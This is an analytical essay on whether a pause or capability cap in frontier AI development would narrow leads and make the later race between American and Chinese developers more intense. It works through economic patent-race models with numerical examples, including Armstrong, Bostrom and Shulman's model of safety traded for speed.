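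Training on a rival's outputs, usually called distillation, seems to matter a good deal to Chinese developers. The blogger mtslive, in *America First*, argues that Kimi K3 borrows from American models, so slowing American companies would probably slow foreign open-weight models too. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about a one-sided American slowdown: Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may provide a better test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under these measures, but it will be hard to separate their effects because both are happening at once.

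A freeze would prohibit training, but a follower could still collect model outputs and save them for when training resumes. Pacing plans may also make more outputs available. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

American and Chinese developers use each other's published methods. DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a training method for reasoning, and mtslive notes that American laboratories use Chinese techniques too. Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from a method, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. Publication narrows the lead only when it helps the developer with fewer chips more. Papers would still appear during a pause on research, and its supporters would want safety researchers to publish more.

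Staff moves currently favour the leader, the United States. Wang says that higher salaries and much more computing power draw many Chinese researchers to American laboratories. They could still move during a pause, but the laboratories might attract them less, because those who came for the computing power could no longer use it for capability work.

Theft could close the gap overnight. Parrack, citing an earlier RAND study, says the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against attacks by a state. This is a judgement about their security and does not show how much has been stolen. A pause would not stop spies, and the leading model would remain the best in the world, and worth stealing, until the pause ended. The extra time would help only if companies used it to improve their security.

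Unlike the other routes, chip smuggling speeds up the follower's own research without passing on any of the leader's knowledge. The AI Futures Project expects China to rely on some smuggled chips and wafers to keep pace in 2027 and 2028. The scale may be limited. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire 2028 domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Legal sales on the scale CFR describes could matter more. A research pause would not stop smuggling or legal sales, and chips that arrived during it would add to the compute overhang.

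## When does a small lead end a race?

A pause could make the later race more intense by bringing back a follower that had given up, or by keeping in one that was about to. Whether that can happen depends on what makes followers give up. In one patent-race model from the 1980s, any lead is enough to make the follower give up, even a lead of one day.

### A one-day head start

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms trying to make the same discovery. The first to succeed gets a patent worth V, and the other gets nothing. Research costs each firm c a year. A firm's success rate, μ, is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, and it rises with experience, the time the firm has already spent on research. A firm therefore expects to earn μV − c a year, which is negative at first and becomes positive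 once the firm has enough experience.

Both firms work at the same fixed speed, so the one that started first always has more experience, as long as it carries on. The late starter could still win by luck, but it can't leapfrog, or move ahead in expected progress. The model also assumes that one firm alone would make a profit, that two firms that both carried on until the discovery would each make a loss, and that a firm that stops can't rejoin the race.

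In an invented example, a patent is worth 100 and research costs each firm 40 a year. A firm's success rate rises in proportion to its experience, and a lone firm would need two years on average to succeed. It would expect to spend 80 and make a profit of 20. If two firms started level, one of them would succeed sooner, after about 17 months on average. Each would expect to spend about 57 for an even chance of winning 100, an expected loss of about 7.

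If one firm starts a day earlier, the other quits on the first day. Once a firm has about two months' experience, the least productive part of the work is over, and it could break even by staying to the end. The leader reaches this point a day before the follower, and from then on it will stay whatever the follower does. The follower is still just short of breaking even and now faces a rival that is certain to stay, so it would quit then. Because it can foresee this, it quits at the start rather than paying about 7 for two months of research with less than a 1% chance of making the discovery in that time.

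Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, meaning preemption by an arbitrarily small lead. The follower drops out even though it would have won almost half the time if it had stayed to the end.

The argument excludes threats that a firm would not carry out when the time came. If the follower could commit in advance to researching until the end, the leader would drop out instead. A government that had committed to funding a national AI project whatever the cost would be close to that position.

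This model doesn't allow for a pause, because a firm that stops can't come back. But we can treat the end of a pause as the start of a new race from wherever the firms then stand. A freeze doesn't change firms' positions, so a follower that would have quit before the freeze would also quit after it.

The effect of a cap depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the leader in the example halts with a year's experience. By the same arithmetic, a follower needs about four months' experience to break even against it. If the cap let the follower go from one month's experience to three, the lead would shrink from eleven months to nine, but the follower still could not break even. If the cap lasted until the follower had five months' experience, the follower would stay in the race afterwards because it had already got through enough of the costly early work. It would still be seven months behind and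 could not pass a leader that kept going.

### Overtaking through a second stage

Followers have more reason to stay in the race when research comes in stages. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm must first make a preliminary discovery, such as a workable concept, and then turn it into a patentable design. Everyone learns immediately when a firm finishes the first stage.

In another invented example, the patent is worth 100. In the second stage, a firm succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year and pays 20 a year. A firm alone in the second stage expects to make (0.5 × 100 − 20)/0.5 = 60. If both firms are there, each expects to make 30. In the first stage, a firm succeeds at a rate of 0.4 a year and pays 18 a year.

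Once one firm finishes the first stage, the other quits, because continuing would cost 18 a year for a 0.4 rate of reaching a position worth 30, or only 12 a year. Until then, each firm is competing for a position worth 60, and 0.4 × 60 is 24 a year, more than the cost. Both therefore race through the first stage, and each expects to make about 7.5. If both carried on to the end regardless, each would lose about 2.5, so a small lead might have seemed likely to end the race here too.

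In this example the success rates are constant, so neither firm is ahead until one of them finishes the first stage. If the first-stage rate rises with experience, one firm can be behind before then, and the follower's behaviour depends on the costs and the prize. It may quit at the start, compete until a certain date and then quit, or compete throughout. It may compete because it might finish the first stage early and leapfrog the leader. The reward for leapfrogging is larger if it happens early. A leader that has been in the first stage for long enough won't quit after being overtaken, because it is probably close to finishing the stage itself.

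In AI, the equivalent of a first stage might be a new training method that makes much of the leader's know-how obsolete. A pause that allowed research on paper but no large training runs would give every developer time to look for such a method. A follower that could never have caught up using the old method would then have a reason to stay in the race.

### Catching up unseen

A follower can also overtake by working unobserved. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a race in which progress is certain. In each period a firm can stay where it is, take one step towards the finish, or sprint, which covers two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Each firm knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period but not what it is doing now.

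Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and a sprint costs 4. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the leader were sure to take a single step, the follower could sprint, finish in the same period and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have spent 4 when 1 would have been enough. Each therefore has to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader sprints 60% of the time, while the follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise quits.

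A follower that is two steps behind quits at once, because even if it sprinted, it would still be behind a leader that took a single step. A larger prize doesn't change this. Firms that are level both sprint, as long as the finish isn't too far away. A race between equals therefore begins with both firms sprinting and ends with one continuing alone at the slower, cheaper pace.

The longer it takes firms to see each other's progress, the larger the gap a follower can contest. If this delay halves, so that firms can do only half as much work before being seen, the follower competes only when it is half a step behind or less. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the gap, and a small lead is again enough to preempt the follower. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the follower's prospects would be less bleak if discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long.

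Hidden research during a freeze works in much the same way, except that the leader has stopped advancing. A follower that secretly breaks the freeze can catch up if it needs less time to do so than the other side needs to notice. The catch-up time shrinks during a freeze, so inspections that are fast enough at first may become too slow. In Gan's calibration, inspectors who took eight months to discover secret research would be fast enough at the start of a freeze but too slow well before two years had passed.

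Verification could also make the race after a pause less intense. Even without a pause, secrecy around AI companies' newest systems delays what rivals learn about each other. If a pause put outside evaluators inside every company and their findings reached rivals quickly, this delay would be shorter afterwards, and fewer followers could close the gap unseen. Evaluators who reported only to a government would not have this effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of AI development, longer secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain.

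### Positions where the next move decides

Harris and Vickers (1985) model a race without luck or secrecy in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*. Two players take turns spending money, and each amount spent moves a player a known distance towards the finish. The first to arrive wins the prize. In the doctoral thesis that includes this joint work, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), Vickers describes the aim as establishing exactly how far ahead a player must be for its rival to give up.

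A textbook chapter, *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, has a version of the race small enough to solve by hand. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each player. On its turn, a player can stay where it is, give up 1 to take one step, or give up 4 to take two. If both players stay put on consecutive turns, the race ends without a winner.

If both players are within two steps of the finish, whoever moves first goes straight there and wins. If only the leader is within two steps, the follower can't finish on its next turn, and if it moved closer, the leader would finish first. So the follower spends nothing, and the leader takes one cheap step at a time. The same reasoning applies further back. If both players are three or four steps away, whoever moves first can get within two steps while the other is still outside that range, and so wins.

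| Leader's distance | Follower's distance | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | Whoever moves first |
| 1 or 2 | 3 or more | Leader |
| 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | Whoever moves first |
| 3 or 4 | 5 or more | Leader |
| 5 | 5 | Whoever moves first |
| 5 | 6 or more | Leader |
| 6 | 6 | Whoever moves first |
| 6 | 7 or more | Leader |
| 7 or more | 7 or more | Nobody, since the prize is not worth the cost |

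Vickers uses "safety zones" for positions where one side wins regardless of who moves next, and "trigger zones" for positions where the winner depends on who moves next. The value of a lead varies with how far the players are from the finish. A one-step lead wins outright when they are two and three steps away, but gives no advantage when they are three and four steps away.

Suppose that the leader is three steps away when a cap begins, and the follower is eight. If the cap lets the follower advance to five, the follower still gives up when the race restarts. The outcome changes only if it gains one more step and reaches four, because whoever moves first after the restart then wins. Moving first, the follower could win by sprinting once and then taking two single steps, for a total cost of 6, just less than the prize.

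Even then, the extra effort doesn't last long. If the leader is three steps from the finish, the follower is four, and the leader moves first, the leader takes one step, as it would have done alone, and the follower quits. In Harris and Vickers' general model, too, competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all. In such a race, a pause that brought a follower back might change who wins without making competition much more intense.

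The follower gives up because the leader could speed up if challenged, even though the leader never has to. If a rule takes away that ability, the follower has no reason to quit. In an exercise in the textbook chapter, both players are three steps from the finish, and the one that moves first may spend no more than 3 in total, which is exactly what it would have spent to win without the limit. The limit rules out a sprint, so its rival can beat it to the finish, and it loses. If the limit applied to both players, the first mover would still win.

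This matters for proposals that slow only the developers at the frontier, such as Amodei's waiting period. A follower well behind the frontier would know that the leader could not respond at full speed. A mutual pause with equal limits after the restart would not create this weakness.

### What counts as being ahead

In the textbook race, the two players value the prize about equally and pay the same costs. Harris and Vickers let them differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they turn money into progress. A player that is further from the finish can then still make its rival give up.

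Vickers works out an example in which progress rises with a power η of spending, with η between 0 and 1, so that doubling the money less than doubles the speed. As the players' turns become more frequent, the trigger zones shrink to a line. If the players are equally patient, a player that is Y away from the finish is exactly matched with one that is X away when

Y/X = (V_Y/V_X)^η,

where V_Y and V_X are the values that each of them puts on the prize. If η is one half, a player that values the prize four times as much can be up to twice as far from the finish and still win. On this view the capability gap is a poor guide to whether a government would give up, because governments may value being first at AI much more than companies do. A gap in computing power also counts, since the player with more chips gets further in the same time. A pause that kept the capability gap constant but relaxed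 export controls could still move a follower into contention.

Vickers also considers a player whose only aim is to stop the other from winning, such as a monopolist that wants to keep a newcomer out. From many starting positions, neither player moves. The challenger knows that the defender would outrun any attempt, and the defender has no reason to move until the challenger does. If one power cared mainly about stopping its rival from winning, and could see the rival's progress, the two might stand still without an agreement. The defender can be behind as long as it is close enough to respond, so a pause that let it catch up could make this standstill easier to reach.

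### Why AI followers have not quit

A small lead has not ended the race in AI. Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies have kept releasing new models while behind. The 1980s models of races leave out several features of AI that help explain this.

The most important reason a small lead may not end the race is that a company that is behind can still make money by selling its product. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if two firms could both profit from continuing, each would continue whatever the other did, so neither could use a lead to make the other drop out.

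*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest in which players can choose between steady progress and a gamble that may move them forward or back. A follower that isn't too far behind stays in and gambles, even if the gamble is worse on average than steady progress. It quits only beyond a certain distance, which grows without limit as the prize increases relative to the cost of competing. Without the randomness, a small lead is again enough to preempt the follower. With a prize as large as AI companies expect, the model implies that followers would stay in the race even from far behind. Modestly narrowing the lead would then rarely bring in a new competitor, because most followers would already be competing.

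Followers in AI also benefit from diffusion, whereas every firm in the 1980s models has to pay for all of its own experience. In the one-day example, a follower that could copy the first four months of work would have no reason to quit. Copying alone wouldn't let it pass the leader, but it would make staying in the race much cheaper.

AI companies' reactions to news of a rival's progress fit a race that they still think they can win. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that such news should encourage a follower if the lead can be contested and discourage it if the lead is insurmountable. OpenAI says it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is weak evidence about the larger race because it is one episode about one mathematical problem.

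Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm that stops must drop out of the race. They do this to exclude strategies in which firms stop, watch each other and start again. Their model therefore has limited application to a mutual pause, which depends on those strategies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to pause and resume at any time.

The older models also leave out any shared disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes one, whose risk depends only on the most advanced firm's technology and comes from developing that technology further. In this model, catching up to a leader that stands still adds no risk by itself, so a narrower lead is dangerous only if it leads someone to push the frontier forward later.

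*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three AI laboratories and shows that the prize for leading and the shared risk interact. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger but keeps the whole benefit of a better chance at the prize. When racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, removing the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and a coordinated pace. If the laboratories have first been made to count the whole danger, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. So the desire to be first, the only motive in the 1980s races, remains a large part of the problem even when everyone shares the risk.

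Followers in AI are still competing at the present gaps, so a pause would bring few developers back into the race. Its effect on the later race depends more on whether developers already competing would work harder against a closer rival. In the model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), where progress is uncertain, both sides work harder as the gap closes.

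## Does effort rise as the gap closes?

In the best-known economic models of uncertain races, including Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, effort rises as the gap closes, and the leader works harder than the follower. If AI development works this way, a cap that lets followers catch up would make the later race more intense, even if none of them had been about to quit. But the result depends on what the firms are racing for and how their past research helps them. In some later models, firms spend the most when they are far apart.

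### A tug of war

Harris and Vickers called their main model a tug of war, and Hammond and Pete describe it in *Stake-governed tug-of-war and the biased infinity Laplacian*. A counter starts in the middle of a track. On each turn both firms choose how hard to work, and more effort gives a firm a better chance of winning the turn. The winner pulls the counter one step towards its own end, and the first firm to get it there receives the patent. The counter's position therefore represents the lead, and a firm wins by getting far enough ahead, regardless of how much total progress the two firms have made.

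An invented version can be solved by hand. The prize is worth 1, and a firm wins it by getting three steps ahead. A firm that chooses effort x spends x²/2 a year, and the lead shifts toward it at a rate of x steps a year. Firms do not discount future payoffs.

Let V(k) be the value of being k steps ahead, with k negative for a firm that is behind, and let e(k) be that firm's effort. A firm adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which here means that its effort equals the value of one step forward:

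e(k) = V(k+1) − V(k).

What the firm expects to gain from its own effort, after paying for it, must also balance what it expects to lose through its rival's:

e(k)²/2 = e(−k) × e(k−1).

This rule gives the effort at every other position once we know the effort at a tie. A firm one step behind works half as hard as a tied firm, a firm one step ahead works as hard as a tied one, and so on outwards. The values of the six steps from defeat to victory must add up to the whole prize, which sets the scale.

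| Lead in steps | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The leader never works less than the follower, and total effort falls quickly as the lead grows. If a cap let a follower two steps behind catch up, total effort would more than triple. After a freeze, effort would resume at its old level.

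The leader works harder because the race is most expensive when the firms are level. Two level firms expect to spend about 0.59 between them competing for a prize of 1, so a level position is worth only 0.20 to each. With a lead of two steps, their expected total spending is only 0.15. When the lead is one step, gaining a step improves either firm's chance of winning, but it takes the follower into the most expensive part of the race and the leader further from it. The next step is therefore worth 0.32 to the leader and only 0.16 to the follower.

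Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, gives the same explanation for a simpler contest in which a player can only be ahead, level or behind. Both players try hardest when level, because effort can then both win a lead and prevent falling behind. A leader's effort can only protect its lead, and a follower's can only help it catch up. Rasmusen never published the paper and admits that a proof for longer contests is flawed, but the two-period version doesn't depend on that proof.

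*Racing under uncertainty* (Cao, 2014) finds that the follower is similarly discouraged under a wider range of cost functions and when the players are unequal. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (Hammond, 2025) studies games in which two players spend money to push a randomly moving counter along an endless line. Both spend heavily when the counter is in one region, which Hammond calls the battlefield, and their spending falls rapidly outside it.

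Hammond finds that the battlefield can be anywhere on the line, because every point is alike and the players fight wherever each expects the other to fight. The hardest competition might therefore come at whatever gap both sides regard as decisive, not necessarily at a tie. Hammond also finds that the pattern depends on the players valuing winning about equally. Any difference in how much they value it destroys the pattern in the version with continuous movement, and only small differences leave it intact in the step-by-step versions. Two companies with similar products may have nearly equal stakes, but it is much less clear that two governments would.

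### A race to a finish line

In most ideas of an AI race, unlike in a tug of war, the distance to some goal matters as well as the lead. The goal might be a system that can automate AI research. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a race of this kind, in which the first firm to complete two steps wins the prize and each firm always knows how many steps its rival has completed. In the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up.

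The equations in the working-paper version of Grossman and Shapiro (1985) allow a worked example. The prize is again worth 1 and effort x costs x²/2 a year. A firm completes its current step at a rate of x a year, so an effort of 0.5 means an average wait of two years. Firms now discount the future at 10% a year. The method is backward induction, which solves the last stage first and uses the result to solve the stage before.

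Suppose first that both firms are one step from the end. If each chooses effort x, the position is worth

V = (x − x²/2)/(0.1 + 2x)

to each of them. The best effort equals the gain from success, so x = 1 − V. Together these give 1.5x² − 0.9x − 0.1 = 0, so x is about 0.70 and V is about 0.30.

Next, suppose that the leader is one step from the end and the follower two. The leader gains 1 if it succeeds, and drops to a position worth 0.30 if the follower does. The follower moves up to that position if it succeeds, and gets nothing if the leader finishes. If the leader's effort is x and the follower's is y, their positions are worth

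V_L = (x + 0.30y − x²/2)/(0.1 + x + y) and V_F = (0.30y − y²/2)/(0.1 + x + y),

and the best efforts are x = 1 − V_L and y = 0.30 − V_F. Solving these gives 0.47 for the leader and 0.25 for the follower. The leader's position is worth 0.53 and the follower's 0.05.

Finally, if both firms are two steps away, the first to succeed moves to the position worth 0.53 and leaves its rival in the one worth 0.05. The same method gives an effort of 0.35 for each firm.

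| Position | Efforts | Total effort | Total spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both two steps away | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Leader one step away, follower two | 0.47 and 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Both one step away | 0.70 and 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.48 |

If a cap halts the leader one step from the end until the follower draws level, total effort after the restart is 1.39, nearly twice the 0.72 that the two firms would have put in had the leader kept its advantage. Spending more than triples, because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The race also ends sooner, taking about 9 months on average from the tie, compared with about 20 from the unequal position.

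Both firms work harder when they are tied. The follower's next step now wins the whole prize instead of a position worth 0.30, and the leader no longer has the advantage that made finishing quickly less urgent. Each firm's effort also raises the other's, because a harder-working rival makes a firm's current position less valuable and so increases its gain from finishing. A firm one step from the end would choose an effort of 0.36 with no rival, 0.47 with a rival two steps from the end, and 0.70 with a level rival.

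This effect depends on how close the firms are to the goal as well as on whether they are level. Two firms that are both two steps from the goal put in about the same total effort as a leader and a follower one step apart. A cap that brought developers level far from any goal they cared about would therefore change the race much less than one imposed just short of it. Harris and Vickers also studied a race in which each firm's own distance from the goal matters, and they obtained their two results there only under certain conditions.

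Suppose a firm must also pay a fixed cost of 0.04 a year to stay in the race, on top of x²/2. The follower then quits as soon as it falls behind, and the leader continues alone with an effort of 0.44. If the follower reached the last step, it would stay, and total effort would be 1.46, more than three times as much. But halting the leader would not be enough to bring the follower back, because the missing step would cost it at least 0.28 on average and the position it would reach is worth only 0.27. The follower would return only if copying the leader made the step cheaper, so in this example the effect of a cap depends on diffusion.

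The example also shows why the leader would object to a cap. If the follower draws level, the value of its position rises from 0.05 to 0.30, while the leader's falls from 0.53 to 0.30. Their combined value rises slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61, so the leader could profit from selling its knowledge if the follower paid enough. Grossman and Shapiro discuss such licensing deals and note that they intensify competition afterwards. A cap has the same effect on the race as a licence that the follower gets for free.

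### When knowledge accumulates

In both of these races, a firm's chance of making its next advance depends only on its present effort, not on the work it has already put into that advance. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops this assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about followers.

In Doraszelski's model, a firm makes the discovery at the rate

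λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its present effort and z is the knowledge it has built up from past effort, some of which fades over time. The constants λ and γ determine how much each of them matters. The exponent ψ determines whether more knowledge helps in proportion (ψ = 1) or by more and more (ψ = 2). Doraszelski could not solve the model by hand and used a computer to solve it for 1,458 combinations of assumptions.

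When the benefit of stored knowledge is proportional to its amount, the follower always spends more than the leader. A firm with a lot of stored knowledge may well make the discovery soon anyway, so it can ease off, while the follower spends more to make up for having less. In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms hold in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout and the gap shrinks, but the follower wins only about 28% of the time.

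In this version, two firms with a given total of knowledge spend the least between them when they are level and the most when they are far apart. A cap would probably make the race less intense, because the follower would need to spend less as it learned more. The leader might respond to a stronger rival by spending more, but in Doraszelski's simulations a firm's own stock of knowledge affects its spending more than its rival's does.

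The result changes when knowledge brings increasing returns. In 74% of the cases with ψ = 2, competition is fiercest when the firms are level, as in the older models. In these cases a firm with more knowledge gains more from adding to it, which offsets the temptation to relax.

Because the formula adds the two terms, a firm with enough knowledge can also win without further effort. Doraszelski points out that if past knowledge helped only when combined with present effort, the leader would have more reason to spend, and the follower would be less likely to outspend it.

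### Races without an end

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models two firms that innovate in a race with no end, and measures the gap between them by how many innovations one is ahead. Hörner finds that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests either when it is far enough ahead, to make its lead durable, or when it is behind, to regain the lead and keep its rival from getting too far ahead to catch.

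A cap that reduced a large lead might calm the race by moving the leader out of the range of leads in which it was trying to pull away from its rival. Or it might intensify the race by giving new hope to a follower that had fallen too far behind to try.

Even in a race with no finish line, effort can be highest when competitors are tied, if being tied is unprofitable. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which two firms sell competing products and a follower must catch up before it can take the lead. When the firms are level, they compete on price and earn little, so both have a strong incentive to get ahead by innovating. This incentive is stronger the more directly their products compete.

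In a simple case of their model, each innovation is so large that a firm one step ahead has nothing to gain from further research, so it stops. Suppose the leader earns 1 a year and nobody else earns anything, effort x again costs x²/2, the discount rate is 10% and there is no copying. Their equations then give an effort of 1.32 for each level firm and 0.52 for a follower, so total effort is about five times as high when the firms are level as when one leads. The follower does research even though drawing level earns it no profit, because it must catch up before it can take the lead.

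At the other extreme, when innovations are very small, a leader works about as hard as a firm in a level pair. A follower can close any gap with one success, so it has more to gain the further behind it is, and its effort rises roughly in proportion to the gap. If a level firm's effort is one unit, a pair five steps apart puts in about six units in total, and a level pair puts in two.

The same total effort can produce different amounts of progress, though. A follower's work only brings it up to the leader's level, while two level firms are both trying to advance the frontier, meaning the best technology that anyone has. Aghion and colleagues calculate that, if every firm worked equally hard, the frontier would move twice as fast in a level industry as in any other. So even if a pause reduced total effort by closing the gap, it could speed up progress at the frontier, where new dangers from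 AI are most likely to appear.

### Which assumptions fit AI?

Each model roughly captures one feature of AI development. Which is the better guide probably depends mostly on what the developers think they are racing for. If they expect a decisive threshold, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself, the two-step race fits better, and a pause just below the threshold would be the worst time to let a follower catch up. If they expect to go on selling better products indefinitely, the models without an end fit better. Developers may well differ in what they expect. A government that fears a permanent loss of power may expect a decisive threshold, while a company may expect continuing competition for customers.

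The profit motive that Aghion and colleagues describe seems to be present in AI, where companies with similar models compete on price and customers can switch between them. *The Power Game* (2026), an anonymous draft paper on competition between two AI laboratories, compares two kinds of reward. In one, the first laboratory to solve a problem takes all the value of the solution. In the other, the better laboratory goes on selling its service and earns the value of its advantage. In the draft's equations, pulling slightly ahead of a level rival is worth four times as much in the second case. The draft is a weak source, but its logic is standard. When customers can choose freely between two equally good products, neither seller earns much.

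AI development falls between the older models and Doraszelski's in the role of stored knowledge. Data, code and experienced staff carry over from one AI model to the next, so past work matters, but it doesn't produce a better model without new experiments and training runs. Knowledge therefore seems to complement present effort, which by Doraszelski's reasoning makes the leader more likely to work hard. AI systems that speed up AI research would also bring increasing returns, and in that case competition is usually fiercest when the race is close, in Doraszelski's model as in the older ones.

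Diffusion affects effort in two opposite ways. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, easier copying makes tied firms work less, since a new lead would not last, but it also makes ties more frequent, which raises effort. When innovations are large, a little copying speeds up progress at the frontier and a lot slows it down. Doraszelski finds that if the loser can freely imitate the discovery, each firm would rather let the other pay for it, and the race becomes a waiting game. A pause that gave followers time to study the leader could therefore weaken the incentive to lead, if developers expected more pauses.

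Leapfrogging could also weaken the link between the gap and effort. Rasmusen notes that the model's results depend on the lead changing one step at a time. If a single success can take a player straight from behind to ahead, the players' effort in a given period is the same at every gap. For AI companies that often pass one another with a single release, a pause that changes the lead by a few months should change their effort little.

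The strongest reason to doubt a doubling of effort is that AI companies can't buy research without limit. In the worked race, a firm can always speed up by spending more, but an AI company has a limited number of chips and already uses many of them for research. The company in Larsen and Dean's example starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research. If it stopped serving customers and moved all its computing power to that research, it would have 1.56 times as much for it, and by the square-root rule in Gan's model the research would go only about 1.25 times as fast. When many laboratories try to buy more chips at the same time, part of the extra spending raises the price of chips, a central point of *The Power Game*.

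The compute overhang after a pause would relax this limit. Much of the resulting speed would come from the chips themselves, whether or not the gap had narrowed, so an assessment of a pause should not also count it as an effect of the narrower gap. But a closer race could affect how developers used the new chips. A leader with a rival close behind might assign fewer of them to customers or safety research than a leader far ahead would.

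These limits affect rivals differently. A cap can't bring the leading American companies much closer together, and their effort is probably near its ceiling. But a cap could change the American lead over China a good deal. In the tug of war, a follower's effort responds strongly to the gap. But a Chinese developer that drew level might be unable to increase its effort much, because it is already short of chips, unless its government moved chips to it from elsewhere. The extra effort might then come mainly from the American side, where companies have more chips in other uses and the government could relax its rules.

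Experiments with human players offer mixed support for the prediction that effort rises as the gap closes. A laboratory test of Harris and Vickers' theory found only limited support for it, while players in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* tried hardest when they were tied.

### Faster is not yet more dangerous

These models don't include the possibility of a disaster, so the only loss from the quicker finish in the worked example is the money the firms spend competing with each other. In a race for a drug patent, a quicker finish could even benefit the public, which gets the drug sooner.

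If AI arrives earlier, there is less time for safety research, which is a drawback even if every developer tests as carefully as before. In the example, a cap would have to last at least 11 months to make up for the lost time, and longer if safety work goes more slowly during a pause than alongside new development. But the follower also takes time to catch up. If it worked on the missing step with an effort of 0.25 for as long as the cap lasted, it would need four years on average, and the cap would delay the end of the race far more than the tie brought it forward. If it could copy the leader quickly, it might need only a few months, and the race could end sooner than with no cap.

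Effort may also be a poor guide to how risky the work is. In Liu's contest, followers gamble before they quit, and if the gamble is moderately good, the leader also takes it when the follower is close to dropping out, to end the contest. Players in that model take the biggest risks when the gap is wide, which is when players in a tug of war spend least. A narrower gap could then mean more research and fewer gambles, but it would still be more dangerous if developers sped up by spending less time on testing.

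## Does a narrower lead make racers give up more safety?

Some models of races include the risk of a disaster and let each competitor decide how much safety to trade for speed. In most of them, a narrower lead makes competitors less careful, but the size of the effect varies widely. The effect can reverse if the follower hates losing so much that it would rather gamble, and it can disappear if nobody can pull ahead again.

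### The gap divided by the enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

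A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with a safety level of s, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and could then expect about s − Δ. Conceding is at least as good as long as

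s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety is therefore the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than that, the follower would take fewer to get ahead.

With an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it concedes (0.5 × 0.4) or cuts its own safety enough to overtake (0.5 − 0.3). If the gap halves to 0.15, the leader's safety halves to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

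Narrowing a wide lead doesn't reduce the leader's safety at first. With an enmity of 0.6, the leader takes every precaution until the gap falls below 0.6. In these units, a gap of 1 is the ground a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If that would save a year, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and the leader's safety is 0.83. If it would save only three months, the same lead is a gap of 2, and even a two-month lead would be enough for complete safety. A pause that narrowed leads would therefore do the most harm where skipping precautions saves the most time.

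A legal minimum could more than make up for a narrower lead. Suppose neither team may go below a safety level of 0.5. With a gap of 0.15, the follower cannot beat a leader that chooses 0.65, which is safer than the 0.5 the leader chose with a gap of 0.3 and no minimum. The narrower gap still reduces safety, since with a gap of 0.3 and the same minimum the leader could choose 0.8.

### When luck matters

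In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model's structure but adds luck. If one state's performance is k higher than its rival's, its odds of winning are exp(mk) to 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 when m = 5 and 2.7 to 1 when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the rule of gap divided by enmity applies again.

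Solving their equations for an enmity of 0.6, with each state knowing the other's capability, gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 31% | 62% | 75% |
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 100% |

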